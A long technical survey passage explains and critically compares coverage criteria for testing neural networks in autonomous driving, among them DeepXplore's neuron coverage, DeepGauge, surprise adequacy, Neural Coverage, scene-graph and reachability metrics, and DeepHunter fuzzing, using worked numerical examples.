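Pei and colleagues ran the tool on three variants of DAVE-2, which they had trained on Udacity's road images. Starting from 2,000 seed images and changing only the brightness, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements per network, the first in about half a second. A disagreement doesn't prove that any network is wrong, because there is often more than one acceptable response on the road. The method also misses any mistake that all the networks share, which is a real possibility here because the three have similar designs and were trained on the same images.

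Like the single input mentioned earlier, ten randomly chosen test inputs ran all the code but left most neurons inactive. A neuron counted as active if its scaled activation exceeded 0.75.

| Networks | Code coverage | Neuron coverage of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| Everyday photographs | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Steering models | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |

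Neuron coverage stayed below 34% for all fifteen networks in the study, including those that detect malware. A low score alone does not mean that activating the remaining neurons would reveal errors.

In another experiment, DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage of the steering models in 10 to 12 seconds, starting from 12 road images. This figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. The experiment also seems to have used the tool's usual threshold of 0, which is the easiest to exceed, and its usual changes in brightness. Tests can therefore reach full coverage of the other layers with few road scenes and no rain or snow.

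To see what the coverage term contributes, the team ran the search on handwritten digits with and without it. In three trials, the term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The measure of diversity rose by 7% to 30%, which the team considered worth the loss. But this measure is the average distance between the generated images and their seed images, so a search that made the same change more strongly every time would also score higher without producing more varied tests.

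### Ranges and extremes in DeepGauge

Ma and colleagues replaced the threshold shared by all neurons with a separate range for each neuron. They ran all the training images through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Several criteria divide up the activations inside this range or count those outside it.

*k-multisection neuron coverage* divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

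k-multisection coverage = sections reached / (k × number of neurons)

*Neuron boundary coverage* counts activations outside the range. Each neuron supplies two items, one above its range and one below:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) / (2 × number of neurons)

*Strong neuron activation coverage* uses only the upper side:

strong activation coverage = neurons pushed above their range / number of neurons

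With four sections per neuron, the clear image covers the first section of A, the third of B and the fourth of C, for a score of 3/12. The foggy image adds the second section of A and the fourth of B, raising the score to 5/12. C's activation of 1.2 is outside its range, so it adds no section, but it raises boundary coverage from 0 to 1/6 and strong activation coverage from 0 to 1/3.

DeepGauge also ranks the neurons within each layer. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. B is the most active neuron for both images, so top-1 coverage stays at 1/3. *Top-k neuron patterns* counts the different combinations of top-k neurons across all layers. If the example network had only this layer, both images would have the same top-1 pattern, B, and the count would stay at 1.

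The number of test images limits the k-multisection coverage score, which affects how a tester should read it. One image can reach only one section per neuron, so n images can score at most n/k. The two images in the example could have reached at most 6 of the 12 sections. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs with k = 10,000, which limited the score to 50%, and measured 13.5% for VGG-19, a large classifier. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised the score to about 19%, but it also raised the limit to 100%.

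The pattern count has a similar problem. Even with k = 1, the 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns in VGG-19, so the count gave little information beyond the number of images.

Boundary coverage often cannot reach 100% either. Many neurons replace negative sums with zero, so if such a neuron's lowest activation in training was zero, no image can produce a lower one. If this is true of A, B and C, their boundary coverage cannot exceed 3/6. Ma and colleagues suspect this is why strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage in their results.

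The ranges also depend heavily on rare training images. If one image with glaring sun had raised C to 2 during training, the foggy value of 1.2 would fall within C's range. Strong activation coverage would fall from 1/3 to 0, and 4-section coverage would rise from 5/12 to 6/12, although the tests and the network's weights had not changed. Counting only activations well outside the range can reduce this effect. When the team required a margin of one standard deviation, the boundary coverage of a digit classifier fell from 8.6% to 1.1% on ordinary test images.

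### Whether DeepGauge's scores respond to unusual images

Ma and colleagues tested their criteria by adding adversarial examples to ordinary test images. For one digit classifier, 10,000-section coverage rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They concluded that higher coverage could indicate a better chance of finding defects.

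The adversarial examples doubled the size of the test set, and none of these scores can fall when images are added. The comparison has no control that adds 10,000 ordinary images instead, which would also have raised coverage to some extent.

The results for VGG-19 partly make up for the missing control. Strong activation coverage rose from 4.6% to 10.5% and 9.8% with two methods of making adversarial examples, but only to 4.7% with a third, Carlini/Wagner. The size of the test set alone therefore cannot explain the larger increases. But the Carlini/Wagner result also shows that adversarial images can leave this score almost unchanged.

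In road testing, boundary coverage may rise because the tests include a kind of fog that the training images lacked. It may also rise because the image generator has produced invalid images, since a road rotated by 60 degrees can also push neurons outside the ranges seen in training. Testers should discard invalid images before calculating the score.

### Whether one neuron affects the next

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) score pairs of neurons in adjacent layers because a neuron influences the output only through the layers that follow it. They adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a criterion from aviation software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome.

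The example decision is true if ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4). It is true when a = 5, b = 1 and c = 0, and false when a is changed to 2 and the rest stays the same. These two tests show that the condition on a affects the decision. Four tests are enough to show this for all three conditions.

Sun and colleagues treat the neurons in one layer as the conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. A neuron switches when its sum changes sign, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero. But a neuron can also change considerably without switching, so they define four criteria, each comparing two test inputs.

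| Criterion | Earlier neuron | Neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches, while no other neuron in its layer does | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes considerably, while no neuron in its layer switches | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches, while no other neuron in its layer does | Changes considerably without switching |
| Value-value | Changes considerably, while no neuron in its layer switches | Changes considerably without switching |

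The tester decides what counts as a considerable change. The score is the share of neuron pairs for which at least one pair of tests meets the conditions.

Suppose the example also has a neuron D in the next layer that computes 2A − B + C. Its sum is −0.3 for the clear image and 0.2 for the foggy one, so the fog switches D on. A, B and C are above zero in both images, so sign-sign coverage is 0 out of 3 pairs. If a considerable change means at least a doubling or halving, only A qualifies, because it triples. This covers the pair A and D, so value-sign coverage is 1 out of 3.

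The calculation also shows that neuron coverage can miss an activation that determines whether another neuron turns on. At a threshold of 0.5, A counts as inactive in both images, but in the foggy image it contributes 0.6 to D's sum. Without that contribution, the sum would be −0.4 and D would stay off.

Sign-sign coverage does not fully isolate the effect of one neuron, because the other neurons in the layer may change a great deal as long as they do not switch. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, the tested neuron falls from 0.4 to 0, and the sum for the neuron it feeds into falls from 0.8 to −14. But a neighbour of the tested neuron also rises from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 accounts for the whole −14. If only the tested neuron had changed, the sum would have been 0, which the paper does not count as switched off. The two tests still count as covering the pair formed by the tested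 neuron and the one it feeds into, even though the neighbour caused the switch.

The criteria are demanding because the number of pairs grows quickly. One of the team's digit classifiers has only 378 hidden neurons, but they form 22,852 pairs in adjacent layers. To find a second input for a given pair, the team fixes which neurons are on or off. This reduces the network to linear equations and inequalities, which a solver can use to search for a suitable image. Each solver call took half a second to one second on a laptop, so one call for every pair would take three to six hours.

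The team kept only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, which reduced the number of pairs from 22,852 to 3,020. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed similar. For networks too large for the solver, they used a gradient search, which may fail to find a pair of inputs even if one exists.

On ten small digit classifiers, the generated tests reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, but the reverse is not true. This makes sign-sign coverage the stricter requirement, but does not show that it finds more of the errors a driver would care about.

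### Combinations and paths

Combinations of neurons in the same layer can also matter. A network might handle fog and a sharp bend separately but fail when both occur, because two groups of neurons become active together for the first time. In ordinary software, combinatorial testing looks for such failures by covering combinations of a few settings at a time instead of every possible combination. According to Ma and colleagues, DeepCT applies this idea to interactions between neurons within each layer, to find defects with relatively few tests.

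A simple version counts the on/off combinations for each pair of neurons. Neurons A, B and C form three pairs with four combinations each, or 12 in total. At a threshold of 0.5, the clear image turns on B and C but not A, which covers one combination per pair, or 3/12. The foggy image turns on the same neurons, so it adds no coverage. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and 19,800 combinations, and counting groups of three or more neurons increases the number much further.

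*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) looks for the neurons that mattered most for a particular output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this step layer by layer back to the pixels. The shares in every layer add up to the output.

If D were the output for the foggy image, its value of 0.2 would consist of 0.6 from A, −1.6 from B and 1.2 from C. C contributes most to D's activation, and B reduces it. Top-1 coverage would have selected B because it has the largest activation.

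The most relevant neurons in each layer form what Xie and colleagues call a critical decision path. Neuron path coverage, or NPC, builds on these paths as follows:

1. Find the path for every training image.
2. Within each predicted class, group similar paths into clusters and merge each cluster into one typical path.
3. Find the path for each test image and compare it with the typical path of its cluster.
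4. Measure the coverage from the differences.

One variant compares which neurons belong to the paths, and the other compares neuron activations along the typical path. A high score means the network reached its outputs in many different ways during the tests, including ways unlike those typical of training.

The paths seem to identify important neurons. Masking the outputs of the neurons along them changed the predictions in 98.9% of cases on average. The method requires the network's weights as well as its activations, and it has to process the whole training set before the first test.

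### Neural Coverage, a score for a whole layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that most of these criteria are wrong to measure neurons individually. The neurons of a layer work together, they reason, so a criterion should describe how the layer's activations are distributed. They also reject thresholds and sections because activations vary continuously. Their paper, published at the ICSE software engineering conference in 2023, lists eight requirements for a criterion. Among other things, it should describe the distribution, run efficiently on graphics cards, update with little computation after each new test and need no settings chosen by the tester.

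Yuan and colleagues found that coverage calculations took up more than 80% of the time in tests guided by existing criteria. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), is based on variance and covariance. Variance measures how widely one neuron's activation spreads around its average. Covariance measures whether two neurons rise and fall together. For a layer l with m neurons, the score is

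NLC of layer l = (1/m²) · Σ |cov(i, j)|,

where the sum covers every pair of neurons i and j in both orders, and each neuron paired with itself, which gives its variance. The score of the network is the sum over all layers.

With the clear image alone, NLC is 0 because a single image has no spread. With both images, A and B each lie 0.1 from their averages and C lies 0.15 from its average. The variances are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0225, which sum to 0.0425. The covariances are 0.01, 0.015 and 0.015, and each counts twice, which adds 0.08. Dividing the total of 0.1225 by 9 gives a score of 0.0136.

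### The 2026 critique of Neural Coverage

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage criterion. They require that a coverage score never fall when a test set grows, because running another test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised. NLC can fall, because variance shrinks when new values lie close to the average.

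This happens in the example if the tester adds an image with lighter fog that gives activations of 0.2, 1.5 and 1.05, halfway between those of the other two images. The NLC score falls by one third, from 0.0136 to 0.0091. Neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and the other counts in DeepGauge would stay the same or rise.

Yuan and colleagues had proposed a remedy, which is to update the score only when a new test increases it and to discard other tests. But then the result depends on the order of the tests:

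| Order of the images | Score after two images | Score after three images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, thick fog, light fog | 0.0136 | 0.0136 (light fog discarded) |
| Clear, light fog, thick fog | 0.0034 | 0.0091 (all three kept) |

Kim and colleagues measured how the order of the test images affects the coverage score by shuffling the images 20 times for each of three classifiers on two collections of images. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on small images and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on larger photographs. Differences of this size could reverse a comparison between two similar test sets. Fixing the order would make the result repeatable, but the choice of order would still be arbitrary.

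They also object that NLC has no upper limit, so a tester cannot judge from a score of 0.0136 how much remains to be done or when to stop. Their other objection is that one layer can dominate when the layers are added up. The last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every classifier they tested, so NLC was in practice close to a score for that layer alone. They recommend reporting each layer separately.

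They suggest the determinant of the covariance matrix, the table of all the variances and covariances, as a better summary of a layer. The determinant reflects the volume over which the activations spread. They acknowledge that it takes more computation and does not solve the problems of order and falling scores. Another practical drawback is that one neuron that never changes makes the determinant zero for the whole layer. The determinant is also zero in the example, since two images can only define a line.

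The evidence for NLC is also disputed. Yuan and colleagues report that it tracks the diversity of a test set more closely than earlier criteria. Their comparison assumes that 10,000 original images are more diverse than a set made by adding noise to 100 of them. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how it is measured. By one method, which groups images into clusters, 40 well-chosen images represented the diversity of all 10,000.

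Yuan and colleagues partly answer the objection about stopping in their paper, arguing that coverage of a network is not directly comparable to code coverage and that developers should simply try to increase NLC. Kim and colleagues agree that the score can guide a test-generation tool, but not that developers can use it to decide when testing is complete. The older counts are easier to interpret for that decision, despite their arbitrary thresholds and sections.

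### The criteria side by side

The last column shows the score for the clear image alone, followed by the score for the clear and foggy images together. N is the number of neurons.

| Criterion | What it needs besides activations | Items to cover | What a high score means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A threshold | N | Most neurons exceeded the threshold at least once | 2/3, 2/3 |
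| k-multisection | Training ranges, k | k × N | The tests fill the ranges seen in training | 3/12, 5/12 |
| Boundary | Training ranges | 2 × N | Many neurons left their training ranges | 0, 1/6 |
| Strong activation | Training ranges | N | Many neurons exceeded their training maximum | 0, 1/3 |
| Top-k | k | N | Many neurons ranked highest in their layer | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Sign-sign | Sums before the cut-off at zero | Pairs in adjacent layers | Many neurons switched together with one in the next layer | 0, 0 |
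| Value-sign | The same, and a definition of a considerable change | Pairs in adjacent layers | Changes in many neurons went with a switch in the next layer | 0, 1/3 |
| Pairs of neurons | A threshold | 4 per pair in a layer | Many on/off combinations occurred | 3/12, 3/12 |
| Neuron paths | Weights, training paths, clusters | Depends on the clusters | The network reached its outputs in varied ways | not calculated |
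| NLC | Nothing | No fixed number | Activations vary widely, separately or together | 0, 0.0136 |

The paper that introduced neuron coverage measured it on steering models, and DeepTest later computed it for Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. The two papers' figures are not comparable because the first used a threshold of 0.75 in its ten-image test of the DAVE-2 variants, while DeepTest used 0.2. Ma and colleagues tested their criteria only on image classifiers, as did Sun and colleagues. Xie and colleagues designed NPC mainly for classifiers, and Yuan and colleagues tested NLC on networks that classify or generate images and text.

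DeepGauge's criteria apply unchanged to a steering model, because every neuron has a range of values on the training data, whatever kind of output the network produces. For a recurrent model such as Chauffeur, Ma and colleagues suggest treating a sequence of images as one input and following the network over a fixed number of steps.

The other criteria need more adaptation. Sun and colleagues recognise an error by a change of class, so a steering test would need a tolerance in degrees instead. NPC forms its clusters within each predicted class, so a tester would first have to divide the steering angles into groups such as left, straight and right. NLC works with any output, but in a DAVE-2 model the last layer may not dominate the score as it does in classifiers. That layer is a single neuron, and its variance cannot exceed 1 for steering values between −1 and 1.

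## Coverage criteria that compare tests with training data or road scenes

Most neuron-level criteria count neurons or ranges of activation, so they lose information about how unusual an activation is. Strong activation coverage, for example, counts a neuron that barely exceeds its training maximum the same as one that reaches ten times that value. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed scoring each test image by its distance from the training data. Other researchers count the traffic situations in the tests without examining the network.

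### Surprise adequacy

An image's activation trace is the list of activations that the image produces. In the three-neuron example, the clear image has the trace (0.1, 1.4, 0.9) and the foggy image has (0.3, 1.6, 1.2). Surprise adequacy compares a test image's trace with the traces of the training images, and there are two ways to calculate it.

The likelihood-based score measures how rare a trace is. The software places a small bell curve on each training trace and averages the curves to estimate a density f̂, which is high where many training traces lie close together. The score is

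LSA(x) = −log f̂(x),

so it rises as the density falls. Suppose the trace contains only neuron C, three training images gave it activations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Test image | Activation of C | Estimated density | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Foggy | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Strong glare | 2.0 | 0.015 | 4.18 |

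Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result for all three images. The surprise score distinguishes the fog from the glare, but strong activation coverage does not.

The distance-based score works only for classifiers. It divides two distances:

DSA(x) = a / b

Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace with the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. If a is 3 and b is 6, the score is 0.5. If a rises to 9, the score rises to 1.5, which means the image is much less typical of its class.

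A steering angle is continuous and has no classes, so b is undefined for a steering model. Kim and colleagues point out that using a alone would not be enough, because a trace can be far from one training trace and still lie in a crowded region. They therefore use only the likelihood-based score for steering.

### Surprise coverage

To score a whole test set, the tester chooses an upper bound U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and counts the buckets that contain at least one score:

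surprise coverage = buckets reached / n

For example, four images have scores of 2, 5, 5.5 and 31, and the range from 0 to the upper bound of 40 is divided into eight buckets of width 5. Each bucket includes its upper limit but not its lower one.

| Score | Bucket | New bucket? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0, up to 5 | Yes |
| 5 | above 0, up to 5 | No |
| 5.5 | above 5, up to 10 | Yes |
| 31 | above 30, up to 35 | Yes |

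The coverage is 3/8. With four buckets of width 10, the same images would give a coverage of 2/4, so the result depends on the bucket settings. Each image can fill only one bucket.

The upper bound is necessary because an image can be arbitrarily surprising, and the most surprising images may have nothing to do with driving. Kim and colleagues chose the bounds by hand. They used 150 for DAVE-2 and 5 for Chauffeur, with 1,000 buckets for each, so the two coverage scores are not comparable.

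### Results on DAVE-2 and Chauffeur

The team started with Udacity's 5,614 test images and added three groups of 700 images that DeepXplore had altered. The table shows how DAVE-2's coverage changed.

| Test images | Surprise coverage | Neuron coverage | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 30.0% | 79.6% | 1.0% |
| Plus images with one black rectangle | 42.0% | 80.3% | 10.6% |
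| Plus images with several small rectangles | 42.0% | 80.5% | 10.6% |
| Plus images with changed lighting | 76.0% | 83.1% | 13.2% |

The small rectangles filled no new buckets, so the larger number of images cannot by itself explain the other increases. Lighting changes, which are among the simplest alterations, produced the largest increase. The team calculated surprise from DAVE-2's second convolutional layer. Early layers respond to edges and contrast, which may explain why lighting had a large effect.

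Adding 3,000 images made with random combinations of DeepTest's simple transformations raised Chauffeur's surprise coverage from 48.9% to 58.4%, but its neuron coverage only from 22.1% to 22.8%. The Chauffeur images with higher surprise scores also tended to be harder for a person to interpret, so a tester who tries to fill the top buckets may collect invalid images. Kim and colleagues want test images that are surprising, but not excessively so.

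### Retraining on images chosen by surprise

The same team tested whether surprise can help choose images for retraining. They took 100 altered images at random from the lowest quarter of the surprise range, and did the same for the lower half, the lower three quarters and the full range. They then trained DAVE-2 for five more passes through the chosen images and repeated the experiment 20 times. The table gives the average error on the altered images.

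| Alteration | Before | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lower three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rectangle | 0.421 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Several rectangles | 0.096 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| Lighting | 0.382 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.060 |

Retraining reduced the error by 87% for the single rectangle and by a similar amount for lighting. The choice of surprise range made almost no difference, and the full range was never the best. The evaluation also included the images used for retraining, so the gains on new images may be smaller. (The paper labels these figures mean squared errors, but as in the DeepTest paper, they may be root mean squared errors.)

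The paper's best-known result is an improvement of up to 77.5%, but it comes from a classifier of handwritten digits. Accuracy on one type of adversarial example was 15.60% after retraining with images from the lowest quarter and 27.69% after retraining with images from the full range. The difference is 12 percentage points, or 77.5% of the lower figure. Across all the networks and types of altered image, the full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons.

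Choosing images at random from the full range is close to ordinary random sampling, provided few images exceed the upper bound. The experiment therefore suggests that leaving out surprising images can be harmful, but it does not show that choosing images by surprise works better than choosing them at random.

### Labelling costs and later refinements

Labelling new images is expensive. If surprise predicts how well a network handles an image, testers can reduce labelling costs by leaving many unsurprising images unlabelled. A 2020 study with the carmaker Hyundai applied this idea to autonomous driving. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) describe the study's method as a variant based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the training traces spread in each direction. A shift of 1 therefore counts for more in a neuron whose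 activation normally varies by 0.1 than in one whose activation normally varies by 2.

Weiss and colleagues identify three practical problems with surprise adequacy:

- **The choice of layer.** On Kim and colleagues' digit classifier, likelihood-based scores from one layer separated a type of adversarial example from ordinary images with a score of 99.6%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Scores from the deepest layer reached only 38.0%, because these adversarial examples looked less surprising than ordinary images.
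- **The cost.** The software compares every test image with every training image. For 5,614 test images and the 101,396 training images that Kim and colleagues list for Udacity, this means about 570 million comparisons.
- **Repeated training.** Training the same network twice gives slightly different weights and therefore different traces. Weiss and colleagues found that the scores can be highly sensitive to these differences.

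Their faster program cut the calculation time by up to 97% without changing the method. They also got comparable results in less time by using only part of the training set, such as a random sample or a selection without near-duplicates. They ran these experiments on handwritten digits, so a tester would have to repeat them for road images. Removing near-duplicates should be especially useful for road images, because consecutive ones are almost identical.

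Retraining a steering model can change its surprise coverage even if the test images and the network's design stay the same. This matters most when a tester compares two software versions, because a difference in coverage may come from the new training run.

### Coverage of a learned input distribution

Coverage criteria can also describe the images without using the activations of the network under test. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and includes criteria for a model's inputs and outputs as well as its internal states.

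Dola and colleagues measure how much of a learned input distribution the test images cover. A separate network learns to compress each training image into a short list of numbers. The tester divides the usual range of each number into sections and counts the combinations of sections that the test images reach. For example, if the tester considers two numbers at a time, three numbers with four sections each give three pairs and 16 combinations per pair, or 48 combinations in total. Each image covers three of these, one for each pair.

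This score stays the same when a developer retrains the steering model, because the compressing network is separate. But it depends on the images used to train the compressing network. If those images show only sunny roads, a realistic snow scene may fall outside the usual ranges and add no coverage. The numbers are also unlabeled, so the tester cannot tell from a missing combination which road to film next.

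### Counting scenes with S3C

A scene graph describes a road scene as a set of objects and the relations between them. Each object is a node, and each relation is an edge, for example "in the left lane" or "near". One node stands for the car under test.

*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) uses scene graphs to measure how well a set of images covers different traffic situations. It simplifies each graph and groups the images by their simplified graphs. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that extracts the graphs from the CARLA simulator. The tool first produces dozens of nodes for points on the road surface and can then replace them with one node per lane.

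The number of possible scenes grows with the amount of detail used to describe them. Suppose a road has three lanes, and each lane can be empty, hold a near car or hold a distant car. This gives 3³ = 27 scenes. With five distance bands instead of two, each lane has six states and the number rises to 216. Too little detail puts dangerous and harmless situations in the same scene, while too much makes almost every image a new scene.

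In simulation with camera-based vehicles, S3C distinguished the kinds of input that cause failures better than existing techniques. Testers can also act on its results more easily than on neuron counts, because a gap such as "no near car in the left lane" identifies the kind of scene to add.

The main difficulty outside a simulator is obtaining correct graphs. CARLA supplies the exact position of every object, but for recorded images another program has to recognise the objects. Woodlief and colleagues report that roadscene2vec, an open-source program for this task, assumes that every road has three lanes, assigns objects to them by their position in the image, and sometimes misreads the scene. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still uses roadscene2vec for real video, noting that few open-source generators are easy to use for extracting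 scenarios.

Adding fog to a recorded image does not move any objects, so a correct scene graph stays the same unless it also records the weather. DeepTest could therefore make a thousand weather images from one seed image without increasing scene-graph coverage. If coverage does rise, the program that builds the graph may have missed a car because of the fog.

### Counting reachable surroundings with PhysCov

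Two scenes with the same objects can require different driving if the car's speed differs. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) therefore combines the sensor readings with the area the vehicle could physically reach.

PhysCov simplifies the shape of the surroundings a car can reach within a time limit and counts the distinct shapes. With a limit of two seconds, a car moving at a steady 10 metres per second can travel 20 metres, so a truck parked 30 metres ahead is outside its reachable area. At 20 metres per second, the car can travel 40 metres, so the truck is inside that area. The same truck can therefore add two shapes to the count, one at each speed.

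A coarse shape takes less computation than a finer one but may merge situations that call for different responses. Hildebrandt and colleagues tested the method with two autonomous vehicles in two simulators and reported a high positive correlation between coverage and the number of crashes found. Such a correlation is convincing only if the comparison controls for the number of tests, because larger test sets tend to have both more coverage and more crashes.

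Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, also found that their coverage and diversity measures correlated strongly with the number of bugs found in simulated driving. They plot the tests on a two-dimensional map where a tester can look for empty areas.

### Comparing traffic patterns in simulation and on real roads

A coverage score can also show which real situations are missing from a simulator. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) compares about 17,000 recorded scenes from six US cities with 2,050 scenes generated in CARLA. It represents vehicles and other road users as nodes in a graph, linked by four relations: leading, following, neighbouring and travelling in the opposite direction.

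They then defined 18 traffic patterns by hand and searched each scene for them. One pattern is a cut-out, in which the car ahead leaves the lane. Overall node coverage was 62%, which apparently means that 62% of road users belonged to at least one pattern. The other 38% could be in important situations that the patterns omit.

| Traffic pattern | Recorded scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One car following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
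| Opposing traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

Simulated data can contain a traffic pattern but at the wrong speeds. In scenes with a car ahead and another in a neighbouring lane, the CARLA data contained too few neighbouring cars travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second. Mühlenstädt and Bause reported a gap if a speed range held at least 0.5% of the recorded cases but its share of the simulated cases was less than 15% of its share of the recorded cases.

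The paper also reports large gaps for combinations such as following and overtaking. These figures are less reliable because the 18 patterns it defines do not include overtaking or merging.

The researchers' own script generated the traffic, so the gaps do not show a general limit of CARLA. With a different script, cut-outs at intersections might be common. The study's method is useful for finding real situations that a simulated test set lacks, but the study did not test a driving system, so it does not show whether filling the gaps would reveal failures.

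The team also trained a network to convert each scene into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. A tester could then search for recorded scenes without a close match in the simulator. This avoids the need to define every pattern in advance, but a person still has to look at the unmatched scenes to find out what they have in common.

### How altered images affect each score

The next table assumes that a tester adds realistic fog to a recorded image without changing the road, the traffic or the car's speed.

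| Criterion | What the tester counts | Effect of the foggy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise coverage | Levels of difference from the training traces | May fill a new bucket |
| Learned input distribution | Combinations of compressed image features | May add combinations, if the model has learned fog |
| S3C | Distinct arrangements of objects | None, unless the graph includes weather |
| PhysCov | Distinct reachable surroundings | None, if the distance readings stay the same |
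| Traffic patterns | Predefined arrangements of road users | None |

Scene-based criteria are therefore better for choosing varied seed images, and surprise for comparing altered versions of the same road. A tester could first select recordings with different traffic and bends, then add weather effects and measure how far each altered image is from the training data.

Even together, these scores don't measure what happens between the modules of a larger driving system. In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) argues that scene and scenario coverage largely treat the system as a black box. Shin proposes corrupting the messages between modules, for example by hiding an obstacle from the planning module for one second. If the fault can change the steering or speed but no test leads to a safety violation, the test set needs another scenario. The proposal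 still needs experiments, and it doesn't apply to DAVE-2, which has no separate modules.

### Coverage in safety standards

According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, the standards ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both provide a framework for defining coverage criteria and measuring coverage in autonomous driving. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, including hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. UL 4600 deals with the safety of autonomous products.

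Schallau (2025), in *Post hoc Scenario based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, connects ISO 21448 with the search for unknown scenarios and unexpected hazards. His method classifies recorded drives by their features, measures which scenarios they cover and checks whether the system met its requirements in each. He demonstrated it with model-scale vehicles. Neither his account nor Mühlenstädt and Bause's mentions neuron coverage, so a developer cannot cite either as evidence that these standards require it.

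Scenario coverage starts from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which a system is meant to drive. An ODD with four kinds of weather, three light levels and five road types has 12 individual conditions, 47 pairs of conditions from different categories, and 60 combinations of all three categories. One test covers three conditions, three pairs and one full combination. Mühlenstädt and Bause note that developers usually measure coverage for single factors or for combinations of two or three.

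Altered images can contribute to this count because weather and light are part of the ODD. Adding convincing fog to a sunny recording could supply a missing combination for a test of the steering model. It would not cover that combination for the whole vehicle, since a stored image cannot show how the vehicle brakes on a wet road or how a laser scanner performs in fog.

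## Whether higher coverage finds more steering errors

Tools such as DeepTest measure coverage because their makers expect it to help find errors. According to Guo and colleagues, this kind of testing assumes that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour. They also list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem in the field.

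The assumption combines two claims, which need different experiments:

1. Among test sets of the same size, those with higher coverage expose more faults.
2. At the same cost, a search that keeps the images that raise coverage finds more faults than a search that alters images at random.

The first claim matters to a tester choosing between two collections of recordings, while DeepTest's guided search depends on the second. The first could be true even if the second is false, for example if a search raises coverage mainly by spoiling images.

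### DeepHunter and coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. A coverage-guided fuzzer reuses an altered input as a new starting point if it reached something new. Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe DeepHunter, which applies this method to neural networks:

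1. Pick an image from a queue, giving preference to images that the tool has not used often.
2. Alter its contrast, brightness, blur or noise, or shift, scale, shear or rotate it.
3. Run the network. If the prediction differs from the one for the original image, save the altered image as an error.
4. If the prediction stays the same, add the image to the queue if it raises coverage, and discard it otherwise.

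Unlike DeepTest, DeepHunter makes at most one geometric change per image, because its team found that several in a row often produced invalid images.

The team started with 500 handwritten digits that LeNet-4, a small classifier, had recognised correctly. They ran DeepHunter for 2,000 rounds with each of five criteria, and once without coverage guidance.

| Guidance | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
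| Top-k neuron coverage | 2,032 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,858 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,743 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 1,124 |
| None (random) | 390 |

This result is the strongest support for the second claim. It includes a random baseline, which the DeepTest paper lacks, and using neuron coverage exposed more than five times as many errors as that baseline.

The rule for picking the next image also affected how many errors were found. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept neuron coverage and changed only this rule. With DeepTest's rule, which continues with the newest image, they found 677 errors instead of 2,096. That was only 1.7 times as many as random testing found.

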